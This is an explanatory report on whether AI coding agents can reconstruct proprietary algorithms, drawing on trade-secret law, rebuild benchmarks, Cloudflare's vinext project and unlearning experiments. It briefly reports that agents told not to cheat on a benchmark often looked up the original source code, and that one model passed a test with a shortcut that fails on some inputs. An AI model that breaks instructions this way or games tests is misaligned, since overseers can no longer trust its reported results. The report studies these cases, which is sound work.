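# Can trade secrets be hidden from AI coding models? Rebuilding proprietary algorithms with AI

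## What is being hidden, and what does a rival start from?

Companies keep many of their algorithms, training methods and engineering techniques private. Secrecy works because a competitor would need time and skilled people to work out the same thing. Coding agents are language models that write code, run it, read the result and try again with little human help, so a competitor that uses them needs less time and fewer skilled people. How much of a private method a rival can recover with a coding agent depends on what the rival is looking for and what it already has.

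### Trade secrets and algorithmic insights

Under the U.S. Code (2021), a trade secret is information of almost any kind, including a method, a process or a program, that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily ascertain it. Its owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The "others" are people who could profit from the information. The commentary to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))* explains that earlier wording referred to "the public". A coding agent changes what a competitor can ascertain in practice, however courts come to read "readily ascertain".

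For AI companies, much of what is worth hiding falls under the heading of algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July report from the research organisation RAND, define these as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. They sort them into three groups:

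- Training insights change what a developer trains, or how. An example is the mixture-of-experts architecture, which routes each input through only part of the network and so saves computation.
- Post-training insights improve a model after its main training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people's preferences between answers steer the model towards more helpful ones.
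- Inference insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or more capable in use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text quickly and the large model only checks the draft.

The definition covers both the bare idea and the know-how needed to make it work. It excludes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), raw datasets, computing power, and general public knowledge. All of RAND's detailed examples come from published papers, so they illustrate the type of thing a laboratory might hide, but we can learn little from them about what laboratories hide now. Better algorithms can save a lot of computing power. By an estimate that the RAND report cites, they halved the amount needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

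### Behaviour, performance and method

In an example from outside AI, a mapping company sells a route planner that finds the shortest route between any two points on a continent faster than any competing product. A rival might want the same behaviour, meaning the same route for the same pair of points. It might want the same performance, meaning equal speed with equal computing resources, and equal accuracy if the planner's answers were approximate. Or it might want the method, which is the procedure and data structures that make the planner fast.

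The behaviour is easy to reproduce in this case. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard textbook method, searches outwards from the starting point, always extending the shortest route found so far, until it reaches the destination. Its routes are provably the shortest, so a planner that a coding agent built on it would match the original on every query, except where several routes tie for shortest. But it would be far too slow. *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* (Farhan and Koehler, 2026) reports that Dijkstra's algorithm can take several seconds per query on a large road network, while methods that process the map in advance answer in milliseconds or even microseconds.

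One of these faster methods is hub labelling. Before any customer asks for a route, the company computes a label for each junction: a list of other junctions, called hubs, with the distance to each. It chooses the hubs so that any two junctions s and t have at least one hub in common that lies on a shortest route between them. A query then needs no search of the map, only a comparison of two lists:

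d(s, t) = the minimum of δ(s, v) + δ(t, v), over all hubs v that appear in both labels,

where δ is a stored distance. The preparation can take hours. In return, *Lower Bounds in the Preprocessing and Query Phases of Routing Algorithms* (2015) puts the speed-up over Dijkstra's algorithm at six orders of magnitude, enough to turn a one-second query into a one-microsecond query. Nothing in the routes themselves would tell the rival any of this.

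Matching the performance would not necessarily reveal the method to the rival either. Contraction hierarchies, another published technique, remove junctions from the map one at a time and add shortcuts that preserve the distances between the neighbours, so that each query searches far less of the map. In the round numbers Farhan and Koehler use to illustrate the trade-off, labels might answer a query in one microsecond and occupy 100 gigabytes, while shortcuts might take a millisecond and occupy 100 megabytes. If customers cannot notice a millisecond, a rival using shortcuts could offer a service that looks the same without learning that the original used labels.

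The rival might still have reason to care about the method once conditions changed. Many fast planners do their preparation for one fixed set of road weights, such as travel times, and revising it takes a lot of computation when traffic changes a large share of those weights at once. Newer methods therefore prepare the road layout separately from the weights. If the company's secret lay in that separation, a rival that had matched its speed only on a map without traffic would still have to do the hard part of the research.

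Published tests of rebuilding software often score only its behaviour. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rebuild 200 existing programs, from small command-line tools to the SQLite database. Submissions may use different algorithms or a different programming language as long as their outputs match. This rule is sensible for a test of software engineering, but it means that a pass is no evidence that the agent recovered the original method.

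### How a coding agent works, and why it needs an evaluator

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it that can read and edit files and run commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command to run. The program runs the command, adds the output to the earlier text, and sends it all back to the model, which can then revise its code in response to an error message or a failed test. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the program condenses the history when it grows too long.

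The loop depends on good feedback. An error message shows that code does not run, but code that runs may still be wrong or slow. An evaluator is a program that scores a candidate solution automatically, so the agent can tell whether its last change was an improvement. For the route planner, a simple evaluator would send ten thousand pairs of addresses to both the original and the copy and count the disagreements. If it also timed the copy, the agent could try different ways of preparing the map and keep the fastest. The rival has no copy of the original method, so it cannot write an evaluator that checks whether the agent has found the same one. If the copy performs as well as the original, the rival can only guess that the methods match. Scoring can also require a lot of computation, since evaluating an idea for training AI models may mean training one.

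Evaluators' tests also have gaps. Yang and colleagues had an agent write nearly 249,000 tests for their 200 programs, with a median of 770 per program, and they acknowledge that no finite set of tests covers everything a program does. Their tests for the interpreter of the PHP programming language ran about 62% of its lines of code, close to the 65% that the developers' own tests reach. A copy could therefore get the behavior of more than a third of the code wrong without failing a test.

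### What the rival starts from

A rival who knows only that a solution exists has the weakest starting point, but at least knows that the search is not hopeless. Mathematics offers a rough measure of how much this helps. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems, each of which had a human proof of at most 12 pages. Under the rules in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the human solutions were still unpublished and each system had one attempt per problem. ProofCouncil, which combines several companies' models, solved nine problems for a total of $1,888. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), spent about $2,000 and solved none, so at this level success depends heavily on which model the rival can use. These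 results probably overstate how well a rival in industry would do. A mathematical problem states exactly what the solver must prove, whereas a company that hears only that a competitor trains its models at a third of the usual cost has no such statement to work from.

A rival is better placed if it can start from public papers and hints. In an earlier First Proof round, no system solved three of the ten problems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) quotes Lauren Williams, a mathematician on the project's team, as saying that the unsolved problems "tended to just be further away" from the existing literature. Several models solved another problem by adapting a published solution to a similar one, in places copying its phrases line by line. Johannes Schmitt, who worked on the best-scoring system, said that some failures were due to one missing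 "critical and unexpected idea". These are impressions from ten problems, but they suggest that a secret method one step beyond a published paper is more at risk than one that depends on an unexpected idea.

With black-box access, the rival can send inputs to the product and see the outputs, but not the code. This gives it behaviour to copy and response times to measure. If the route planner answers a cross-continent query in a millisecond, for example, the rival can be fairly sure that the company prepares the map in advance, which rules out many designs.

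Documentation, tests or a compiled program give the rival even more to work with. Documentation removes much of the guesswork about which inputs to try, and a test suite specifies what the program must do and can serve as a ready-made evaluator. A written description can be short. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026), an existing agent built a new coding agent from a 926-word specification, and the new agent then implemented the same specification correctly from scratch. Coding agents have many public examples, so the model presumably supplied much of what the specification left out, and a description of something novel would have to be fuller.

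Researchers who study compiled programs usually restrict what the AI agent can see. In the set-up that *SpecFirst* (2026) formalises, the agent has the documentation and a program that it can run but not read. It runs the program on inputs it chooses, writes its own code, compares the outputs, and refines the code, which is then scored on hidden tests. Yang and colleagues used file permissions to impose the same restriction and block reverse-engineering tools such as Ghidra, which translate machine code back into code a person can follow. A rival with a purchased copy on its own computer may face no such barrier. These experiments therefore understate what a rival could learn from a compiled program, especially about its method.

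Leaked source code and departing employees give a rival the most to start from. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) calls a rewrite "source-conditioned" when an agent makes it with the original code in its workspace, and contrasts this with an independent implementation, whose author worked without the original at hand. In a source-conditioned rewrite, the rival already has the method, and the agent expresses it in different code. A former employee may bring no files but may remember why the team made each choice and which alternatives failed, details that source code often omits.

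An agent can also end up higher on this ladder than its operator intended. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of automated judges flagged cheating on 20–36% of tasks for three of the models, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40–57% of those models' tasks, so the rates are rough. The programs were open source, whereas a company's private code would have to leak before an agent could look it up.

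### Why short ideas are hard to protect

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that determine how exposed an insight is to rivals. The first is its complexity and size. A prompt format fits into a few sentences, while a full training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The second is access, meaning the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. The third is its medium and location, which could be code, design documents, slides or someone's memory. The fourth is observability, the extent to which outsiders can infer the insight from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, whereas anyone who used a model that reasons at length before answering could see that it did so.

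The most important difference between an idea and a system is size. The rule for answering a query with hub labels fits on one line, so an employee can easily remember it and repeat it to someone else without triggering software that watches for large file transfers. The code that builds good labels for a whole continent is much longer, and a thief would probably have to copy files. Participants in RAND's workshop made the same point about the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, which they thought could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their judgement is informed by 20 experts rather than a count of actual leaks, but the transformer is a strong example in its favour.

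Coding agents make short ideas even more exposed. A rival that overheard one used to need a capable team to turn it into working software, but an agent can now do part of that work. Agents may also weaken the protection that a large system gets from its size, because a rival can rebuild the system instead of smuggling it out. Size still gives some protection, since the rival would have to rediscover the many small decisions in a large pipeline.

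An insight's value to whoever obtains it also depends on its transferability, which is how well it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks, and its shelf life, which is how long it stays valuable. Shelf life can end when a better technique supersedes the insight or when someone else discovers it independently. RAND assesses that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. The recipient's resources also affect the value. A training recipe is of little direct use to a company without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though that company could sell it to one that has them.

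## Can a coding model rebuild a program from its behaviour, documentation and tests?

Coding agents can now reproduce most of the behaviour of many programs without seeing the source code. They get much closer when they have tests to check their work against.

### Probing, copying and repairing

Suppose a payments company sells a small command-line tool, a program that a user runs by typing its name and some inputs. The tool takes the size of a payment and prints the company's fee. According to the manual, the fee is 2.5% of the payment, rounded to the nearest penny. The manual leaves out that the tool rounds half-pennies up on payments below £10,000 and down on larger ones.

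A coding agent that has the tool and the manual, but not the code, would start by running the manual's examples. It would then try inputs that often cause trouble, such as zero, a negative number or a word where a number should be. It would record each output and error message. For a payment of £1.00, 2.5% is 2.5 pence, and the tool prints 3 pence. The agent would infer the rounding rule from this result and write it into a specification: take 2.5% of the payment and round to the nearest penny, rounding half-pennies up.

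Next it would choose a design by picking a programming language and deciding to store money as whole pence, because computers store many decimal fractions inexactly. It would write the code, then run the original and the copy on the same set of, say, 500 random payments of up to £20,000. About half the payments are above £10,000, and one in 40 has a fee that ends in exactly half a penny, so the hidden rule affects about one payment in 80 and the agent should see around six disagreements. One might be a payment of £12,345.00, where the original prints a fee of £308.62 and the copy prints £308.63.

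To repair the copy, the agent would look for what the disagreements have in common and then narrow down the threshold. It would find that the tool rounds up at £9,999.80 and down at £10,000.20. No payment between those two produces a half-penny, so the agent can't find the original code's exact threshold, but any threshold between them would give the same results. It would add the rule and compare again. It would not learn whether the rule came from an old contract or a programmer's mistake.

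The agent's success depends on which payments it tries. If it tried only payments below £10,000, it would never see a disagreement. With random payments of up to £20,000, the chance of missing the rule after n tries is (79/80)ⁿ, which is about 28% after 100 tries and 0.2% after 500.

### ProgramBench

ProgramBench, the test by Yang and colleagues, applies this procedure to 200 real open-source programs. The agent works offline and never sees the tests that will score its copy. A separate agent made those tests by fuzzing, which means running a program on many varied inputs to see how it responds. Unlike a rival, this second agent could read the source code, measure which lines its tests had reached, and write more tests for the lines they had missed.

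When Yang and colleagues published the benchmark in May 2026, none of the nine models they tried passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. All the models did better on small utilities, such as the search tool fzf, than on large systems, such as the video converter FFmpeg or the PHP interpreter.

These scores were low partly because the agents stopped early. Each had six hours and up to 1,000 steps, but in 98% of runs the agent submitted its work before reaching either limit. GPT-5.4 used a median of only 17 commands per program and wrote nearly all of its code in one step, which left little room to compare its program with the original and fix the differences. An average run with Opus 4.7 cost $3.81, and a company that wanted to rebuild a competitor's product would spend more.

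The first complete solution came within a week. Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, reported that GPT-5.5 had solved one program at each of its two highest reasoning settings. Extra reasoning greatly raised the share of programs counted as "almost resolved", meaning that the copy passes at least 95% of its tests. Yang and colleagues' leaderboard of 11 May listed GPT-5.5 at 1.5% on its ordinary setting, 5% on the next and 13.5% on the highest. By October 2026, a mirror of the leaderboard showed Claude Opus 5.5 at 70.5%, or 141 of the 200 programs.

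That is a big change in five months, but "almost resolved" is a generous measure. Every program's tests include very easy ones, such as whether the copy prints a help message. The largest test suite has nearly 15,000 tests, so a copy could fail more than 700 of them and still count. Yang and colleagues therefore rank models by the share of programs whose copies pass every test, and warn that even one failure can point to a serious fault. We can't tell from the 70.5% how many programs Opus 5.5 rebuilt completely. But a copy that passes 95% of the tests may still be a useful start for a rival, whose engineers could fix the remaining faults.

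Scores for Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, are hard to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's safeguards triggered on all of ProgramBench, and that prompts which trigger them may go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A score reported for Fable 5 may therefore reflect Opus 4.8's ability.

### What visible tests and a larger budget add

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with the AI evaluator METR, sets a similar task on 25 programs but gives the agent more help. Besides the documentation and a program it can run, the agent gets example tests and a tool that scores its code against them at any time. Epoch AI holds back about a third of the tests, on average, so that an agent can't pass by storing the right answers. To count as a solution, a copy must pass every test by reproducing the original's text output exactly.

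Opus 4.7, which had completed none of ProgramBench, led MirrorCode at its release with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model still failed on the most complex programs. The two benchmarks use different programs and had very different budgets, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the visible tests. A single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600, and the agent worked on it for 19 days without human help.

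In one case, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. The job took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes it would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. Strictly speaking, the copy failed, because it got one of 2,001 tests wrong, an unusual case in a command for editing dates. A customer might never notice the error unless they relied on that command.

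### Had the models seen these programs before?

All of ProgramBench's programs are open source, and Yang and colleagues say the models had "certainly" seen them during training. If the models had simply recalled the code, their scores would be weak evidence of how well they could rebuild a private program.

To check this, Yang and colleagues made the agents write in a different programming language from the original, so that recalled code would be less useful. Scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for all three GPT models, and hardly changed for the rest. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. So verbatim recall probably doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch AI doesn't rule out that it helps.

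Neither check removes a model's broader familiarity with a well-known tool. A model trained on years of questions and tutorials about the tool has learned what people use it for and where it behaves oddly, which is just as useful in a new language. A company's internal pricing software has no such public record. Epoch AI expects models' ability to rebuild programs to carry over to code that was not in their training data. That seems likely for software that resembles public software, but less certain for software built on unusual rules that only the company knows.

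### The same behaviour from different code

Yang and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the originals, using the 207 attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests. The median copy had 1,173 lines, against 3,068 in the original, and 3 files instead of 15. Copies from the four models they examined most closely had only 10–29% as many functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) as the originals. Some of the difference may be due to missing features, since a copy could fail up to a quarter of the tests and still be included. The two complete solutions from GPT-5.5 were in different languages, C and Python.

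These measurements describe how the agents organised their code, not which algorithms they used. A single long file can contain the same algorithm as fifteen short ones. ProgramBench also doesn't measure speed or memory use, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a copy that passes the tests could be orders of magnitude slower than the original.

Some programs expose more of their method in their output. A compressed file, for instance, records which repetitions the compressor found and how it encoded them. To build a copy that produces identical files, a coding model would have to reproduce those choices, and so recover much of the method. If the copy only had to produce files that the original could open, it could make different choices.

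### Cloudflare's copy of Next.js

In February 2026 the internet company Cloudflare announced that it had used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Next.js is open source, but its maintainer, Vercel, competes with Cloudflare to sell hosting for sites built with it. Gergely explains in *The Pulse* that Next.js packages a finished site in an undocumented format that suits Vercel's systems. Other hosts had to work out that format and adapt to it, and changes between versions kept breaking their work.

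Cloudflare's copy, vinext, avoids the format. It accepts the same website code as Next.js but packages the site with Vite, a widely used build tool. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes being the project's only engineer and directing Anthropic's Claude, which wrote almost every line. The work took under a week and cost about $1,100 in model usage. The copy covered 94% of the Next.js interface, the functions and conventions that developers' code relies on.

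Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with the model and then gave it one task at a time. The model wrote the code and tests for each task, and if a test failed, it got the error output and tried again. Basic versions of the main features worked on the first evening. Faulkner spent most of the rest of the week on unusual cases and wider coverage. Over more than 800 sessions, the model sometimes produced code that looked right but didn't match how Next.js behaved, and Faulkner regularly had to redirect it.

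The copy built a test site between 1.6 and 4.4 times as fast as the original, depending on the version of Vite. Cloudflare ran this benchmark itself on a single site, and didn't measure how fast the finished site served visitors. Still, it is an example of a rival using a different method to beat a product on one measure of performance.

Faulkner attributes the success to four conditions: Next.js has thorough documentation and years of public discussion, which the model had learned from; it has thousands of public tests, many of which Cloudflare could port directly; Vite already handled much of the difficult engineering; and models had recently become good enough to keep a large project coherent. The model also looked at the internals of Next.js when tracking down bugs, so this was not a clean-room rebuild, in which whoever writes the new code never sees the original. A rival copying a private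 product would usually have neither the source code nor the tests.

The case is still relevant to trade secrets because Cloudflare didn't need to discover how the packaging format worked. It could now afford to rebuild the software around the format instead. A company can therefore keep a technical detail hidden and still lose much of the advantage it gave.

### What the tests missed

Critics soon questioned whether vinext was ready for real use. Cloudflare opened its announcement by saying customers were already running it in production, but Gergely points out that the example was a beta site and that Cloudflare called the software experimental later in the same announcement. Vinext also couldn't yet generate pages in advance when building a site, a standard Next.js feature. Gergely counts about 67,000 lines of code in vinext against 194,000 in the core of Next.js. Part of the difference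 comes from leaving out old features, and he suspects that the missing 6% of the interface contains difficult cases.

Security was a more serious problem. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, posting as rauchg, announced that his company had confirmed seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical. Vercel had an obvious interest in finding them, but an automated scanner from the security firm Hacktron also produced 24 validated findings, according to PentesterLab (2026). One flaw could send a logged-in user's private data to everyone else, because vinext stored the page and reused it. According to Hacktron's *vinext*, Vercel's team had independently found a few of the same bugs, and Cloudflare fixed the reported issues.

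Test suites mostly check that a program works for ordinary users, with far fewer checks that it resists attackers, partly because nobody can list every attack. PentesterLab singles out a rule in Next.js for handling certain requests. Like the rounding rule in the payments tool, it appeared in no documentation. A mature product contains many such rules, often added after something went wrong, and a copy that passes all the public tests may lack them.

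Different code can also avoid the original's mistakes. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that none of the new React and Next.js vulnerabilities disclosed in May 2026 affected the latest release of vinext, which has a different architecture.

### Should companies hide their tests?

The vinext project made some developers think of their tests as worth protecting. Tldraw, a company with a popular drawing library, jokingly proposed moving its tests to a private repository, apparently in response to Cloudflare. Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, reported the move as real on 25 February, then added a correction. Tldraw had also proposed, as an obvious joke, translating its source code into Traditional Chinese to make it harder for AI agents to copy.

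The tldraw developer who explained the joke said that moving the tests would slow the company's own development when speed mattered more than ever. The developer also thought the value lay in making good new product decisions, however a company produced its code. Some projects do keep tests private. SQLite's developers publish the database's core tests but keep their most comprehensive suite, TH3, closed, and Gergely notes that they sell access to advanced testing.

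In the vinext project, tests let an agent reach a working copy quickly, but the copy had serious faults in areas the tests didn't cover. This supports a weaker claim than Willison's original post, which argued that a comprehensive test suite is enough for rebuilding "any open source library from scratch". Gergely estimates that AI sped up the project at least a hundredfold, though this is a rough guess because nobody had finished the same job without AI. Developers report average gains of about 10% for their work in general, and he suspects that the difference comes from having tests to verify the result.

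Hiding tests would make rebuilding a program harder for a rival but wouldn't prevent it. Anyone who can run a product can record its outputs and turn them into new tests, as the agent did for the payments tool. But the rival can't easily recreate the company's choice of what to test. A company's tests may include the £12,345 payment because a customer once complained about it, and that single line in a test file would reveal a rule that might otherwise take hundreds of tries to find.

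### Reading the compiled program

A rival with a copy of the program on its own computer can also try to read its code. Companies usually compile software before distributing it, which turns it into machine code that a person can hardly follow. Compiling normally discards the programmers' comments and can discard most of the names they chose, but it has to preserve the logic. A decompiler such as Ghidra recovers that logic as rough source code, and a language model can then suggest meaningful names, explain what each part does and rewrite the code cleanly.

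In the payments tool, the fee calculation might decompile to something like this, with the payment in pence and division that discards any remainder:

if (a >= 1000000) return (a + 19) / 40; else return (a + 20) / 40;

The decompiled code immediately shows the rounding rule that took hundreds of comparisons to find, including its exact threshold. Decompilation can also reveal methods that don't change the output, such as how a route planner prepares its map. It threatens a secret method more directly than copying behaviour does, so some companies obfuscate their compiled code to make it harder to understand.

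Yang and colleagues distinguish their benchmark from work that trains language models specifically to decompile programs, such as a 2024 project by Tan and colleagues. They block decompilation because they want to measure how well models build software from scratch, not how well they can "patch together bits of decompiled code". MirrorCode's agents can't read the original program either, so neither benchmark measures how well models can rebuild a program by decompiling it. A rival can't decompile a product that runs only on its owner's servers, because the rival has no compiled code to read.

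### What behaviour cannot show

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, extrapolates from MirrorCode to suggest that very capable agents might learn to reproduce whatever they interact with, and might eventually build their own industrial civilisation from black-box access to ours. But the benchmark's programs are unusually favourable cases for this kind of copying, because each one runs on the agent's own machine, responds to as many inputs as the agent likes, and shows most of what matters in its output.

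A coding model can miss rare behaviour when it rebuilds a program. If the program behaves differently for one input in a million, an agent trying random inputs needs about three million of them for a 95% chance of seeing the difference at least once. Documentation or a good guess can shorten the search, but an agent with neither has no reason to try the right inputs. If the program is an online service, its owner can also charge for each request or notice millions of strange ones.

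Internal data can also be hard to recover from a program's behaviour. Suppose a lender's software sets interest rates using a table drawn from ten years of loan records. If the table has one entry for each of 200 districts, a rival can recover the whole table with 200 requests. But the rival can't recover the loan records, so it can't check whether the rates are sound or update them when conditions change. If the software instead combines hundreds of facts about each applicant, the rival can only approximate the results, and will be least accurate for unusual applicants.

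A program's behaviour reveals least about methods that affect only the cost of running it. A company might find a way to give the same answers at the same speed with half as many servers. Low prices might be a sign of the saving, but they can also mean that the company is accepting a loss to win customers. A rival could match every output and still pay twice as much to produce it, without knowing that a cheaper method exists.

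## Can a model reinvent an algorithm it has not been shown?

A rival has to reinvent a secret method if nothing they can observe reveals it. Small models can reinvent simple algorithms but usually need detailed hints for harder ones. The strongest models of autumn 2026 found algorithms that nobody had published.

### Making a model forget

A model that writes down Dijkstra's algorithm is probably remembering it, because many textbooks and web pages explain it. Asking for a famous algorithm therefore doesn't test whether the model could have invented it. A fair test would be to train a new model on data that never mentions the algorithm, but doing this for each algorithm would cost far too much.

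In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead trained existing models to forget one algorithm at a time. They chose 20 classic algorithms and three open-weight models: Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct (4 billion parameters each) and Gemma-4-12B (12 billion).

They first taught the model to say that it didn't know the algorithm. To get natural-sounding answers, they replaced the algorithm's name with a random string in questions like "What is the core principle behind Dijkstra's algorithm?", recorded the model's replies, and put the real name back. After about 3,000 such examples, they switched to reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 40–60 questions about the algorithm, and a second model judged them. Only answers that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm earned a reward. Each reply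 had to begin "Okay, I remember it:", so the model couldn't earn the reward just by learning to open with a refusal.

Depending on the model, 90–96% of answers to new test questions then showed no knowledge of the algorithm. Most models kept the bulk of their general coding and mathematics ability.

Next, each model got a programming task that called for the forgotten algorithm. For Dijkstra's, the task was to find the shortest distance from one point in a network to every other point, within a stated limit on the number of steps. The model could write and run code before submitting a program. An evaluator checked the program's outputs and compared its running time with a reference version's. If the program failed, another copy of the same model explained why, without giving the solution, and the first model tried again, for up to 20 rounds.

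Zhao and colleagues ran 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three hint levels. The lowest level gave the model only the task. The next added a general hint. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the hint was to keep choosing the unvisited point that seems closest to the start and use it to update the distances to its neighbours. The highest level described the whole procedure step by step and left the model to write the code.

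### What the hints were worth

Without hints, all three models failed every attempt at 9 of the 20 algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 30.1% of its attempts on average, compared with 80.7% before it was made to forget the algorithms. A high-level hint raised the average only to 38.8%, while step-by-step hints raised it to 72.5%. Gemma-4-12B averaged 35.2% without hints, 40.5% with a high-level hint and 73.2% with step-by-step hints.

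These averages hide large differences between algorithms, as some of Gemma-4-12B's results show:

| Algorithm | Purpose | Before forgetting, no hint | After forgetting, no hint | High-level hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman | Compress data by giving common symbols shorter codes | 94.5% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Bellman–Ford | Find shortest routes when some distances are negative | 93.8% | 34.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
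| Manacher | Find the longest palindrome in a text | 94.5% | 0% | 25.0% | 15.6% |
| Strassen | Multiply matrices | 60.9% | 0% | 0% | 88.3% |

A rival with an evaluator can run many attempts and keep one that works, so it would care less about the success rate than about whether the model ever succeeds. Without hints, Gemma-4-12B recovered Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to connect a set of points, in only 4 of 128 attempts. At that rate, 100 attempts would have a 96% chance of at least one success. Even zero successes in 128 attempts would not rule out recovery, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time would still fail all 128 about 28% of the time.

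Models were much less likely to recover harder algorithms. Twelve of the 20 algorithms belong to problems that Luogu, a competitive programming site, rates as easier, and at least one model recovered 11 of these without a hint. No model recovered any of the six from problems rated harder.

The exception among the easier algorithms was the Boyer–Moore majority vote, which takes only a few lines of code. Given a list in which one item makes up more than half of the entries, it finds that item in a single pass while storing only a candidate and a counter. When the counter is zero, the current item becomes the candidate. Each match then adds one to the counter and each mismatch subtracts one. The other items are too few to cancel all the majority item's votes, so it is the candidate at the end. No model found this method unaided, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded every time when given step-by-step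 hints. A trade secret short enough to leak easily can therefore still be hard to guess.

Gemma-4-12B found another way to pass the majority test. Its program used a fixed formula to choose 64 places in the list, then counted how often each item at those places occurred. Zhao and colleagues rejected the program because it would fail on some lists. Few real lists would make it fail, so a rival might still have been happy to use it.

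### Strassen's seven products

Matrices are grids of numbers, and multiplying them takes up much of the computation in engineering software and AI. For two 2×2 matrices A and B, each of the four entries in the result C is a sum of two products, so the textbook method needs eight multiplications. The top-right entry, for example, is A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. Strassen's algorithm needs only seven multiplications:

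- M₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)
- M₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂)B₁₁
- M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂)
- M₄ = A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁)
- M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂
- M₆ = (A₂₁ − A₁₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂)
- M₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂)

Additions and subtractions then give all four entries:

C₁₁ = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇, C₁₂ = M₃ + M₅, C₂₁ = M₂ + M₄, C₂₂ = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Then M₃ = 1 × (6 − 8) = −2 and M₅ = (1 + 2) × 8 = 24. Their sum is 22, which matches the textbook calculation, 1 × 6 + 2 × 8. The unwanted term A₁₁B₂₂ is subtracted in M₃ and added in M₅, so it cancels. The method saves multiplications by using each of M₁ to M₅ in two entries of the result.

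Removing one multiplication in eight makes a larger difference as matrices grow, because the reduction compounds. A large matrix can be split into quarters, which replace the single numbers in the formulas. Each of the seven products is then a smaller matrix multiplication, which can be done the same way. For a 1,024×1,024 matrix, ten rounds of halving reduce the number of multiplications from 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, to 7¹⁰, or about 282 million. In general, the work grows as n^2.807 instead of n³, where 2.807 is log₂ 7.

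The high-level hint was to split the matrices into quarters and use fewer than eight multiplications. Even without a hint, the task specified a running time of n^(log₂ 7), and a good programmer could read the number seven off that exponent. Gemma-4-12B therefore had strong clues about the approach and the number of products, but it never found the products in 256 attempts. The step-by-step hint included all seven products and the sums that combine them. The model's 88.3% success rate with that hint measures how well it turns formulas into code, and is weak evidence about its ability to invent. Qwen3-4B-Thinking failed the Strassen task without a hint even before it had forgotten the algorithm, so we can't learn anything from its failures afterwards.

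Qwen3-4B-Instruct never recovered the Bellman–Ford algorithm without a hint, but it succeeded in 83.6% of attempts with a high-level one. A company could therefore lose a secret like Bellman–Ford if an employee made a single remark about the general approach. If the secret were more like Strassen's algorithm, a model of this size would still lack the formulas after such a remark.

### Names and feedback

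In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the models' memories intact but stopped them from writing algorithms' names by blocking the pieces of text that begin names such as "Dijkstra", including common misspellings. This time they tested four models that reason before answering, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The average success rate fell by 23.2 percentage points.

The name seems to help a model retrieve the method. The Stoer–Wagner algorithm finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that, when cut, splits a network in two. In its original state, Qwen3-4B-Thinking named the algorithm and wrote a correct program. With the names blocked, it only solved the different problem of cutting off a single point at the lowest total weight. Some of the decline occurred because the blocked pieces also appear in ordinary words. The models' scores on general tests of coding and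 mathematics fell by 3.7 and 6.0 points. A company's private algorithm has no public name for a model to remember, so tests on famous algorithms probably overstate how well models would do with private ones.

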